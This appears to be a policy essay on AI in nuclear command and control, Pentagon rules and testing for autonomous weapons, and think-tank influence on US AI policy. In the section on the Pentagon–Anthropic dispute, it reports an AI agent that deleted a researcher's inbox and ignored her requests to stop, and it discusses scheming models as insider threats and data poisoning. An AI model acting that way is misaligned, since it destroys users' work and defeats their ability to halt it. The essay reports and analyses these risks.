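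These predictions are compatible. A deal would help China catch up if only the United States obeyed it, but would preserve the American lead if it bound both countries equally. The fear of delay is therefore a strong reason to insist on verification before slowing down, but a poor reason to avoid talking. The present dialogue does not require American companies to slow down, and former US officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that it could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. IFP would use the dialogue to prepare verification measures in case the two governments ever want a pacing agreement.

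## What does AI change in nuclear command and early warning?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures for detecting an attack and ordering or withholding nuclear use. The US and Chinese governments have both said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS authors support that commitment, but much of their concern is about earlier steps, where AI could shape what a president believes before making that decision.

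### From sensor to launch order

In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Officers judge whether the signals are real. Senior commanders then brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. The order goes out with codes that prove it is genuine, and crews carry it out. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

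| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a rival's forces | Find missile launchers in satellite images | It mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack |
| Detecting a launch | Separate missiles from other sources of heat | It meets a signal unlike any in its training data |
| Assessing the warning | Combine many sensors into one estimate | Officers accept the estimate without checking it |
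| Advising the president | Compare options and predict the enemy's response | It makes one option look unavoidable |
| Sending the order | Detect intruders in the network | It blocks a real order or passes a false one |
| Launching | Fire without a person | An error becomes a war |

AI is easiest to use in the first step. The US military already uses it to process satellite images and drone video, as Depp and Scharre noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). CSIS's *Left of Launch* describes how image-reading models could detect the movement of mobile missile launchers and direct satellites to look more closely, while a human still made any decision about nuclear use.

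### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the number was suspiciously low for an attack, and the early warning radars had detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile in flight, according to the Irregular Warfare Center.

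Petrov avoided a mistake partly because he had a second source of information and understood enough about an attack to doubt the first. If a computer had merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, he might have had neither. People often cite his decision as proof that a human should stay in the loop, but it doesn't show that a human's presence is enough, or how often other officers would have made the same decision.

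### How much does an alarm prove?

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that in any given hour the chance of an attack is one in a million. The system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of the hours without one. If *P* is the prior chance of attack, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then:

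chance of attack, given an alarm = (P × D) ÷ (P × D + (1 − P) × F)

An alarm from the system has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a million hours, or 114 years, the system would face one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. An officer who knows only that it catches 99.9 per cent of attacks could easily think an alarm was 99.9 per cent certain to be real.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
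|---|---|
| One alarm in calm times | 1% |
| The same, but with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| A second, independent system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm | 99% |
| The second system also raises an alarm, but it repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the prior chance is one in 1,000 | 91% |

An independent second assessment is therefore worth far more than a more accurate first one. The United States already requires two separate sensing methods, such as satellites and radars, to confirm an attack (a practice called dual phenomenology). Depp and Scharre ask whether any AI in nuclear operations should follow the same principle, with two systems that use different algorithms and training data. Otherwise, satellites and radars could both feed the same faulty model, and their agreement would do little to confirm an attack.

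The last row shows why a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis. Leaders who already expect an attack have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, even though the system is no more accurate than before. Petrov's alarm came weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

These figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to establish. Engineers can test a launch detector on test flights and space launches, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no training data exists for fighting a nuclear war. A model that estimated an enemy's intentions would have to learn from simulations, and it could be brittle, working well on familiar cases but failing on strange ones.

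### Why "a human in the loop" is too vague

The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a person would stay involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Depp and Scharre call this a landmark but ask which actions are critical. For example, an officer might give the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch without examining the data behind it. That might satisfy the promise, but Danzig had already warned that this kind of human approval was of little use.

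The wording of a system's findings also matters. If a model trained to recognise missile fuelling reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it has added a conclusion that the images may not support. Depp and Scharre also ask whether operators should see the raw data, and whether they should take part in the analysis or step in only when the machine fails.

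They doubt that the second arrangement can work. Operators are prone to automation bias, and even a sceptical one cannot passively watch a screen for hours and then suddenly spot a fault and take over. They cite the Patriot shootdowns and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. That seems more likely in intelligence analysis, where analysts can learn from their mistakes, than in nuclear warning, where almost all of an officer's experience will be quiet shifts and drills.

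The opposing article in AI Frontiers argues that humans will keep the decision because using nuclear weapons is always a matter of politics and war. That is a good reason to doubt that a government would hand over its launch authority, but it does not address concerns about the information those humans receive. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that existing diplomatic efforts to reduce risk have the same gap because they do not adequately address the new paths to escalation that decision-support systems create.

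### Dead hands and nuclear drones

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. Once someone activates it, sensors reportedly monitor for signs of a nuclear attack. If the sensors detect signs of an attack and senior commanders send no signal within a set time, Perimeter passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

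Perimeter still has a human in the loop, which shows that having one guarantees little. The system had a sensible purpose, because Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait before responding to a doubtful warning, knowing retaliation would follow even if they died. But it also created a new way for an accident to start a nuclear war. Some American analysts have proposed a similar system for the United States. Depp and Scharre want the Pentagon to explicitly rule out such a system and instead make its retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

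A state might also want such a system to frighten its rivals. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and they are seriously concerned that a country like Russia might automate nuclear use.

Depp and Scharre also want the United States to promise not to put nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol only to signal resolve, and then lose contact with it. In 2011 the US military lost a secret RQ-170 drone over Afghanistan, and Iran obtained it. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost their link. American officers have said they dislike the idea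 of uncrewed nuclear bombers, but in 2024 no official policy forbade them. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon.

### Three nuclear rivals instead of two

In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker look beyond the technology to relations among the nuclear powers. Kahl was undersecretary of defence for policy under President Biden. They argue that China's nuclear build-up has turned the contest between the United States and Russia into a more volatile one among three powers, just as all three put AI into their militaries. Washington's relations with both rivals have worsened, while Moscow and Beijing coordinate more closely.

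The report divides the dangers into three groups: AI within nuclear command and communications, changes to the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of conventional forces with nuclear ones. Entanglement means that a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one. For example, a country might disable a satellite to disrupt its rival's ships, but the rival might also rely on that satellite for nuclear warning.

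The nuclear balance depends on whether each side could still retaliate after an attack, and AI could put that in doubt by finding hidden weapons. According to War on the Rocks, AI could analyse data from sensors around submarine ports and narrow sea passages. Land-based mobile launchers are extremely hard to track but easy to destroy once located, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. China and Russia have these launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not.

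A disarming strike would be extremely risky even with very good tracking. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be only 37 per cent. But the country cannot know how well its rival tracks the launchers. If it fears the worst, it may plan to fire as soon as it receives a warning, before enemy warheads land, and then a false alarm could start a war.

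An attacker could also target information instead of weapons, by feeding false data to a warning system or to the AI that interprets it. The paper's three factors for judging any particular use of AI are the role of humans, whether the system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. False data matters for the last two. By these tests, a program that sorts satellite images for several independent analysts is much safer than one that produces the only estimate a president sees.

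The authors make eight recommendations, and several are quite general, such as building expertise and promoting norms. The more useful ones would have the government:

- set policy and technical criteria for exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop;
- consider AI in its reviews of the US nuclear arsenal;
- invest in AI for cyber and space defence, so that rivals have less reason to attack the networks and satellites there;
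- consult allies who rely on American nuclear protection.

They also want measures with China and Russia to reduce risk and manage crises, although they expect little progress soon. The first item on the list is a call for the same definition that Depp and Scharre had requested a year earlier.

### Could AI make deterrence steadier?

Much of the recent writing on the subject is pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot-assisted search for work published since 2022 that found several hundred results, most of them negative about putting AI into nuclear systems. But Depp and Scharre accept that AI could reduce nuclear danger by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, also expects benefits from better warning and tracking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and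 Control* (2025), he writes that AI is likely to enter nuclear command systems within a decade.

The arithmetic supports part of this case. In the example above, false alarms come about once every 14 months. If AI removed nine out of ten, that would fall to about once every 11 years, giving leaders far fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. Faster analysis could also help by cutting the assessment of a warning from, say, ten minutes to four. The president would then have six more minutes, perhaps enough for radars to confirm or contradict the satellites. But commanders could use those same minutes to prepare a faster response. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* asks whether better data and decision support reduce the risk or just make escalation faster and harder to follow.

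Better tracking has a similar drawback. An American commander who can follow Chinese launchers is less likely to suffer a surprise attack, but the Chinese commander may see the tracking as preparation for a disarming strike. Protecting one's own weapons and communications is safer because it doesn't threaten anyone else's forces and reduces the pressure to fire on warning. Horowitz adds that countries confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt risky forms of AI.

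By this standard, the public evidence on American priorities is fairly reassuring. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work. They give cybersecurity for command systems as an example of nuclear work that continues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* instead describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp are more specific about the United States, but neither account can show what China and Russia are doing in secret.

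### What have governments promised?

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France agreed to maintain human control of nuclear launches. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had not made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary contained a similar statement.

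The statement is valuable because China had not joined the 2022 commitment, but it does not define "control", include any checks or mention early warning. Russia did not join either one. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp called the progress since their first article modest.

A month after the Lima meeting, the annual US defence law for 2025 added a statement of policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that "positive human actions" are required to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the measure, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control. That claim is too strong, because the section states a policy but contains no prohibition, funding limit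 or penalty. Its wording on human action also covers carrying out the president's decision, but not the information on which the president bases it.

A bipartisan 2023 bill would have gone further by denying funds to any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea in its draft of the 2027 defence law, which would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A final text was due in December.

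The Senate draft would turn a promise into a legal ban but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill that would forbid that as well.

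## How should the Pentagon test AI and limit autonomy in weapons?

Congress may soon forbid the military to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Pentagon policy allows other weapons to choose their own targets if senior officials approve them and tests show they work as intended. Paul Scharre helped write that policy, and CNAS authors have mostly tried to build on it. Their larger worry is that the Pentagon doesn't yet know how to test systems that learn from data.

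### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

Before he joined CNAS, Scharre led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. A missile that picks out tanks within one enemy formation is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it searched an area for any tank of a certain model.

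Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts them into use. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

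Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles and aircraft. An operator can stop a supervised weapon but does not have to approve each shot. Autonomous weapons that kill people are not exempt, but the directive does not ban them. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review.

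All these weapons, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". It requires trained operators, controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off, but it does not require a person to approve or even watch each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up this ambiguity. A flexible standard makes sense, because a ship's missile defences and a drone that spends hours searching for targets need different kinds of supervision. But that flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that any particular weapon falls short.

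A Pentagon official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense. Scharre (2023) agrees in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the core of the review stayed the same, but reports that the Pentagon tightened some rules and loosened others.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area | Stricter |
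| Changes to an approved weapon | Little guidance on when to repeat the review | New review if its software, mission, targets or surroundings differ substantially | Stricter |
| After the weapon enters use | Tests of later changes to the weapon | Also monitoring for changes in its surroundings | Stricter |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
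| Exempt defensive weapons | Only where people are present | Also at a distance, or on uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials | Looser |

The change to defensive weapons is substantive, because the Navy could now put an air defence system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior review. If the system malfunctioned, there would be no crew aboard to shut it down by hand, so the operator would depend on a radio link that an enemy would try to jam.

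The directive also excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The 2023 text was still the published policy in May 2025. It is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it themselves.

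### Robert Work's principles for combat

Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defence, thought the directive gave commanders too little guidance on using these weapons in battle. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he proposed seven rules:

1. A responsible human chain of command oversees every use.
2. Only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, and this includes activating an autonomous weapon.
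3. Humans can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a human has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it within set limits without further oversight.
6. An attack involves enough human judgement if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision of each later step is optional.
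7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and any unintended attack on noncombatants must lead to an investigation.

Work defends the fifth and sixth with the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so requiring a human to approve every strike would take 40 operators for one bomb. Commanders might switch to unguided bombs and kill more bystanders.

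This is a good argument against supervising every step, but the bomb is an easy case, because someone has chosen the group of vehicles and the attack is over almost at once. A drone that searches for hours may find targets its commander knew nothing about. The sixth principle could cover both weapons, as long as someone launched them deliberately. To satisfy the fourth, the drone's commander must know how the drone will behave in a place it has not yet reached, and that knowledge depends on how well the Pentagon has tested it.

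Work also says that the US military has used weapons with autonomous functions safely and reliably for eight decades. But most of those with long combat records are semi-autonomous. The Navy never used one of the fully autonomous weapons he describes, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, in combat. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested another, LOCAAS, to hunt missile launchers, but never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. The Patriot saw combat and shot down two friendly aircraft. This history is better evidence of the Pentagon's past caution than of the safety of autonomous weapons.

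### Why are learning systems hard to test?

In March, CNAS (2025) published *Safe and Effective*, Josh Wallin's report on how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems. The existing process suits equipment that changes slowly. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, said at the report's launch that the military used to upgrade large software systems every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. Updates to AI may come within hours or days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. In wartime the military can't skip these updates, because an enemy will learn to fool the old version.

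A neural network has no written rules to trace, so engineers have to test it in a sample of situations and infer how it will act in others. The Pentagon's testing office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

Simulators can run many more situations than a test range, but they leave things out. Wallin gives the example of a DARPA dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. The test pilots did so right at the start because of the unusual manoeuvres that had excited the researchers. The simulation had not tested whether pilots would leave the program on.

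Autonomous systems also have to work with one another. Human crews can use intuition and talk to each other when plans conflict, but autonomous systems must be programmed to coordinate, even with systems built by other companies. Wallin examined this problem in a second report, *Lessons in Learning*, which CNAS (2025) released that May. Testers cannot try every combination, so some failures will appear only in use.

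### How much does a perfect test record prove?

Suppose a drone identifies its target correctly in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A drone that attacks no wrong targets in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent, or about 100 wrong attacks in 10,000 missions. Ruling out lower failure rates takes far more testing.

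| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8 years |

If the drone got new software every week, the version being tested would be out of date before testers finished even the first row. They could reuse some results from earlier versions, but only if they knew the update had not changed the relevant behaviour.

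The result also applies only to the conditions in the trials. If all 300 took place in clear weather, they provide no evidence about how the drone performs in smoke. Suppose a tenth of real missions involve smoke and the drone fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 per cent, and an enemy who discovers the weakness will raise that rate by making more smoke.

The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate, which testers need to work out how many trials to run. Since 2023 it has required officials to set minimum standards of risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failure as reducing it to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Scharre welcomed the new standards because they would help determine how safe a weapon must be.

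### What would Wallin change?

Wallin wants the Pentagon to identify which systems raise new problems and concentrate on those. He worries about delay as well as danger, and says that AI for personnel paperwork, for example, should not go through the same tests as a weapon. He would write contracts that require companies to share more about how they designed a system. He would also have operators work with developers from early in a programme and stay in regular contact with testers, with an emphasis on systems whose behaviour operators can understand. In DARPA's case, pilots might have objected to the manoeuvres before anyone built them into an aircraft.

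He also recommends measurable standards for the Pentagon's principles on responsible AI. One principle is that AI should be "governable", meaning that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Testers cannot score that without a specific requirement, such as that a drone must break off an attack within two seconds of an order. Finally, he proposes test safety rules that cover autonomous systems and a shared set of simulators that the Pentagon has checked against reality, a check that the dogfighting program shows is important.

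Other reviews found shortages that better procedures alone won't fix. A 2023 National Academies study concluded that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without significantly better testing. That August, another report found that none of the national test ranges was equipped to test certain systems properly, according to Inside Defense. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for modern test facilities, a trained workforce and testing that continues after a system enters use. An international group that included Chinese and American experts also recommended testing throughout a system's life, according to CNAS (2024).

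Shanahan suggested training some people in each unit to test updates during a war, because units could not send every update to a central facility. A unit would not have time to run 3,000 trials, but it could check that an update had not disabled the off switch or made the system misread a familiar target, and leave rarer faults to a central team.

### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy, which CNAS quotes in *Off Target*, accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) linked the strategy to plans to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon's own AI service, GenAI.mil,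 has since reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026).

Whether the trade-off is reasonable depends on the task. Someone can rewrite a poor memo drafted by a model, but a model that helps choose targets can do irreversible harm. The same sentence in the strategy covers both uses. Because tests can miss misalignment, officials who accept "imperfect alignment" may not know how much risk they have accepted.

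### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public argument over these risks was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Palantir's Maven software, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). Scharre summarised the dispute in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). The Pentagon believed it needed the best models without guardrails to stay ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned against mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

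The Pentagon can fairly argue that officials who answer to Congress and the courts should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier with a veto could leave troops without a tool they depend on. Anthropic can fairly argue that a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and that nothing obliges it to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The directive offers little reassurance to a company with these worries, because it permits autonomous weapons after a review that one official can waive, and it does not address surveillance.

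Better testing could settle only part of the dispute. If the Pentagon could show that a model rarely chose the wrong target, Anthropic would have less reason to object that the model was too unreliable to use in weapons. Its objection to surveillance would remain, because a more reliable model would be better at surveillance.

CNAS has ties to Anthropic, but Scharre did not simply take the company's side. He thought both sides faced the larger question of how people could control a war fought at machine speed. Drone swarms could force human defenders to trust machines with more decisions. But language models make up facts and may repeat analysts' own beliefs back to them. Enemies can also plant false data for a model to find, a tactic Scharre compares to laying land mines. He describes an AI agent that deleted a Meta safety researcher's inbox and ignored her requests to stop. A model that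 schemes against its users would be a new kind of insider threat, and the military would need new ways to monitor it.

He nonetheless praised the strategy's focus on speed and said that testing and other checks would "need to catch up". He did not say which systems should wait for those checks. In April, Foreign Policy (2026) published his longer article on the same dangers, which he said went beyond autonomous weapons.

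### Agents outside the directive

The directive's reviewers may never see some of the newest military AI. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software that suggests targets and on concerns about who governs such agents. If the Pentagon treats the software as a planning tool rather than part of a weapon, the directive does not apply, even though a commander with seconds to choose may do little more than accept a suggestion.

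The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons explicitly excludes cyber operations. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents obtained by The Intercept showing that the military is trying to use autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Agents with the same kind of skill had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. A hacking agent's mistakes can spread further than the damage from most missiles, so it is odd that a missile needs more senior approval.

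*Behind the Front Line*, a paper from CNAS's defence programme, considers near-term opportunities to use AI agents across the Pentagon. Many of these uses would not involve weapons, so they would need a separate system of checks. Congress has ordered part of that system in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including how to test them. The framework could help units avoid duplicating work, but it will not by itself provide the missing test ranges.

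### Does slow testing cost lives?

People who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster argue that delay also does harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the department keeps experimenting with AI even where it has proven results, while China adopts the technology faster. Work's evidence adds a humanitarian reason. Mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and most of those mistakes were human errors. He thinks better automation might also have prevented the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner and killing 290 people in 1988.

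Suppose, for example, that a new defence against drones would save ten soldiers a month, so a six-month delay for testing would lead to 60 more deaths. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance of a serious flaw that the tests would find. Testing first would then save more lives on average only if the flaw would kill more than 600 people. A short-range system that shoots at drones over a base is unlikely to kill that many, so the military should probably field it early. Software that picks human targets for a whole army might kill that many, especially if every unit had the same flaw.

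Commanders can also give a system to one unit, limit where it operates and keep testing while it saves lives there. This is less risky than fielding it everywhere at once and faster than waiting until every test is finished.

Haste can also lead the military to stop using a weapon. Scharre notes that US forces effectively took the Patriot system offline for the rest of the invasion after its second shootdown in 2003. Shanahan warned that if the US raced China to field AI, it would discover the technology's faults in battle, where the enemy would be trying to exploit them.

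Scharre also argues that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change slow the Pentagon down, rather than rules and ethical worries. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. If Scharre is right, cutting tests would save little time, and the Pentagon could speed up more safely by fixing how it buys AI.

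## How much of this has the US government taken up?

The US government has adopted some of what CNAS authors recommended and refused the rest, but adoption alone doesn't show influence. Officials may already have had the same idea or heard it from someone else. The evidence for influence is strong when officials cite a CNAS report or its author helped write the policy, and weaker when a policy resembles a recommendation and came soon after it. When many groups asked for the same thing, CNAS's influence is unproven.

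When the government adopts a CNAS proposal, this is better evidence of CNAS's influence if the proposal is unusual than if it is popular. Suppose officials had a 90 per cent chance of supporting AI testing if they ignored CNAS, and a 95 per cent chance if they listened. Their support for testing would then be almost no evidence that they had listened. But if an unusual proposal had a 2 per cent chance of adoption without CNAS and a 20 per cent chance with it, its adoption would be ten times as likely if officials had listened.

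### What happened under Biden?

The October 2022 chip controls cannot have come from CNAS's reports on smuggling and chip security, because the first appeared a year later. CNAS wrote the reports in response to the controls, to find ways to enforce them.

The best case for CNAS influence is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023. Scharre worked on the 2012 original before he joined CNAS. Michael Horowitz moved from CNAS to the Pentagon in 2022, a year after he and Scharre published their proposals on military AI. He ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, which worked on the revision. Particular CNAS recommendations are harder to find in the revised directive. Robert Work, for example, had proposed principles for using autonomous weapons in combat, but the Pentagon still did not define "appropriate" human judgement.

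The Political Declaration of 2023 resembles the code of conduct that Horowitz and Scharre suggested, and Horowitz worked at the Pentagon when the State Department launched it. The Declaration also requires a responsible human chain of command, as Work's principles did. But diplomats at the UN had agreed on nearly the same phrase for autonomous weapons in 2019, so the shared wording is weak evidence that the Declaration drew on Work's principles.

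Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, three months after two papers by CNAS authors and others had proposed thresholds for frontier models. The order's text and timing match the papers, but employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had helped to write one of them, so any influence was not CNAS's alone. Biden also adopted only the less strict part of the advice, requiring reports but not licences.

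Horowitz and Scharre's list also included human control of nuclear launches. In the same year, the congressionally established National Security Commission on AI, whose vice chair was Robert Work of CNAS, advised the government to seek that commitment from China and Russia. People from CNAS therefore helped to spread the idea before Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024, but CNAS was one of several sources, and Britain and France had already joined the United States in a similar promise.

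### Who moved between CNAS and government?

| Person | Role at CNAS | Government posts |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Work | Chief executive, 2013–14; later co-chair of the AI task force | Deputy secretary of defence, 2014–17 |
| Kurt Campbell | Co-founder, 2007 | White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, 2021–24; deputy secretary of state, 2024–25 |
| Colin Kahl | Co-author of the 2025 report on nuclear risk | Undersecretary of defence for policy, 2021–23 |
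| Michael Horowitz | Co-author of the 2021 report on military AI | Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, 2022–24 |
| Daniel Remler | Senior fellow since December 2025 | State Department adviser on AI policy, for three years before that |
| David Feith | Adjunct senior fellow | State Department, 2017–21; National Security Council, 2025 |

Kahl and Remler wrote their CNAS reports on AI after they left government, so the reports could not have influenced what they did in office. Former officials bring contacts to CNAS, along with a sense of what an agency can realistically do. Of the six, only Horowitz wrote a CNAS report on AI risk and then took a job where he could act on it.

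Critics of the revolving door worry about careers like Feith's. He helped to reorient US policy towards China during the first Trump administration, according to CNAS's *David Feith*. The second administration appointed him senior director for technology at the National Security Council but quickly fired him along with several colleagues, as The Wire China's *David Feith on Trump 1.0 vs Trump 2.0 and China* (2026) recounts. By October 2025 he was speaking as a CNAS adjunct at a conference in Tokyo on subjects that included chip export controls (CNAS's *Geoeconomics Summit 2025* (2025)). He also co-founded a firm that advises companies and investors on technology and strategic competition, according to the research firm Capstone. That one person can help to make the rules, comment on them as an independent expert and advise investors affected by them is a reason for disclosure, though not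 evidence of wrongdoing.

CNAS also works with lawmakers while they are in office. In November 2023 CNAS (2023) announced that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, would chair its new AI Governance Forum. This gave CNAS access to an important legislator, but it does not show that the government adopted CNAS's ideas.

Testimony is harder to connect to a law. Feith has testified to Congress, but there is no clear public link between his testimony and any AI bill now before it. Encode has a much better claim to influence because it helped draft the nuclear provision in the 2025 defence law.

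### The AI Action Plan

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, his officials asked the public what should replace it, and eight CNAS authors answered in March 2025. In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) made 17 recommendations, several of which resemble parts of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published four months later:

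- The CNAS authors wanted the government to understand frontier AI better, and the plan gave CAISI a large role in testing models.
- They wanted research on making models more robust and reliable, and the plan included a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness.
- They wanted tighter export controls, and the plan told officials to explore location checks on AI chips.
- They wanted better screening by companies that make DNA to order, and the plan called for a way to stop malicious customers.

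The plan also included a virtual proving ground for military AI. Josh Wallin, one of the eight, had proposed shared simulators for the Pentagon in a separate report that month.

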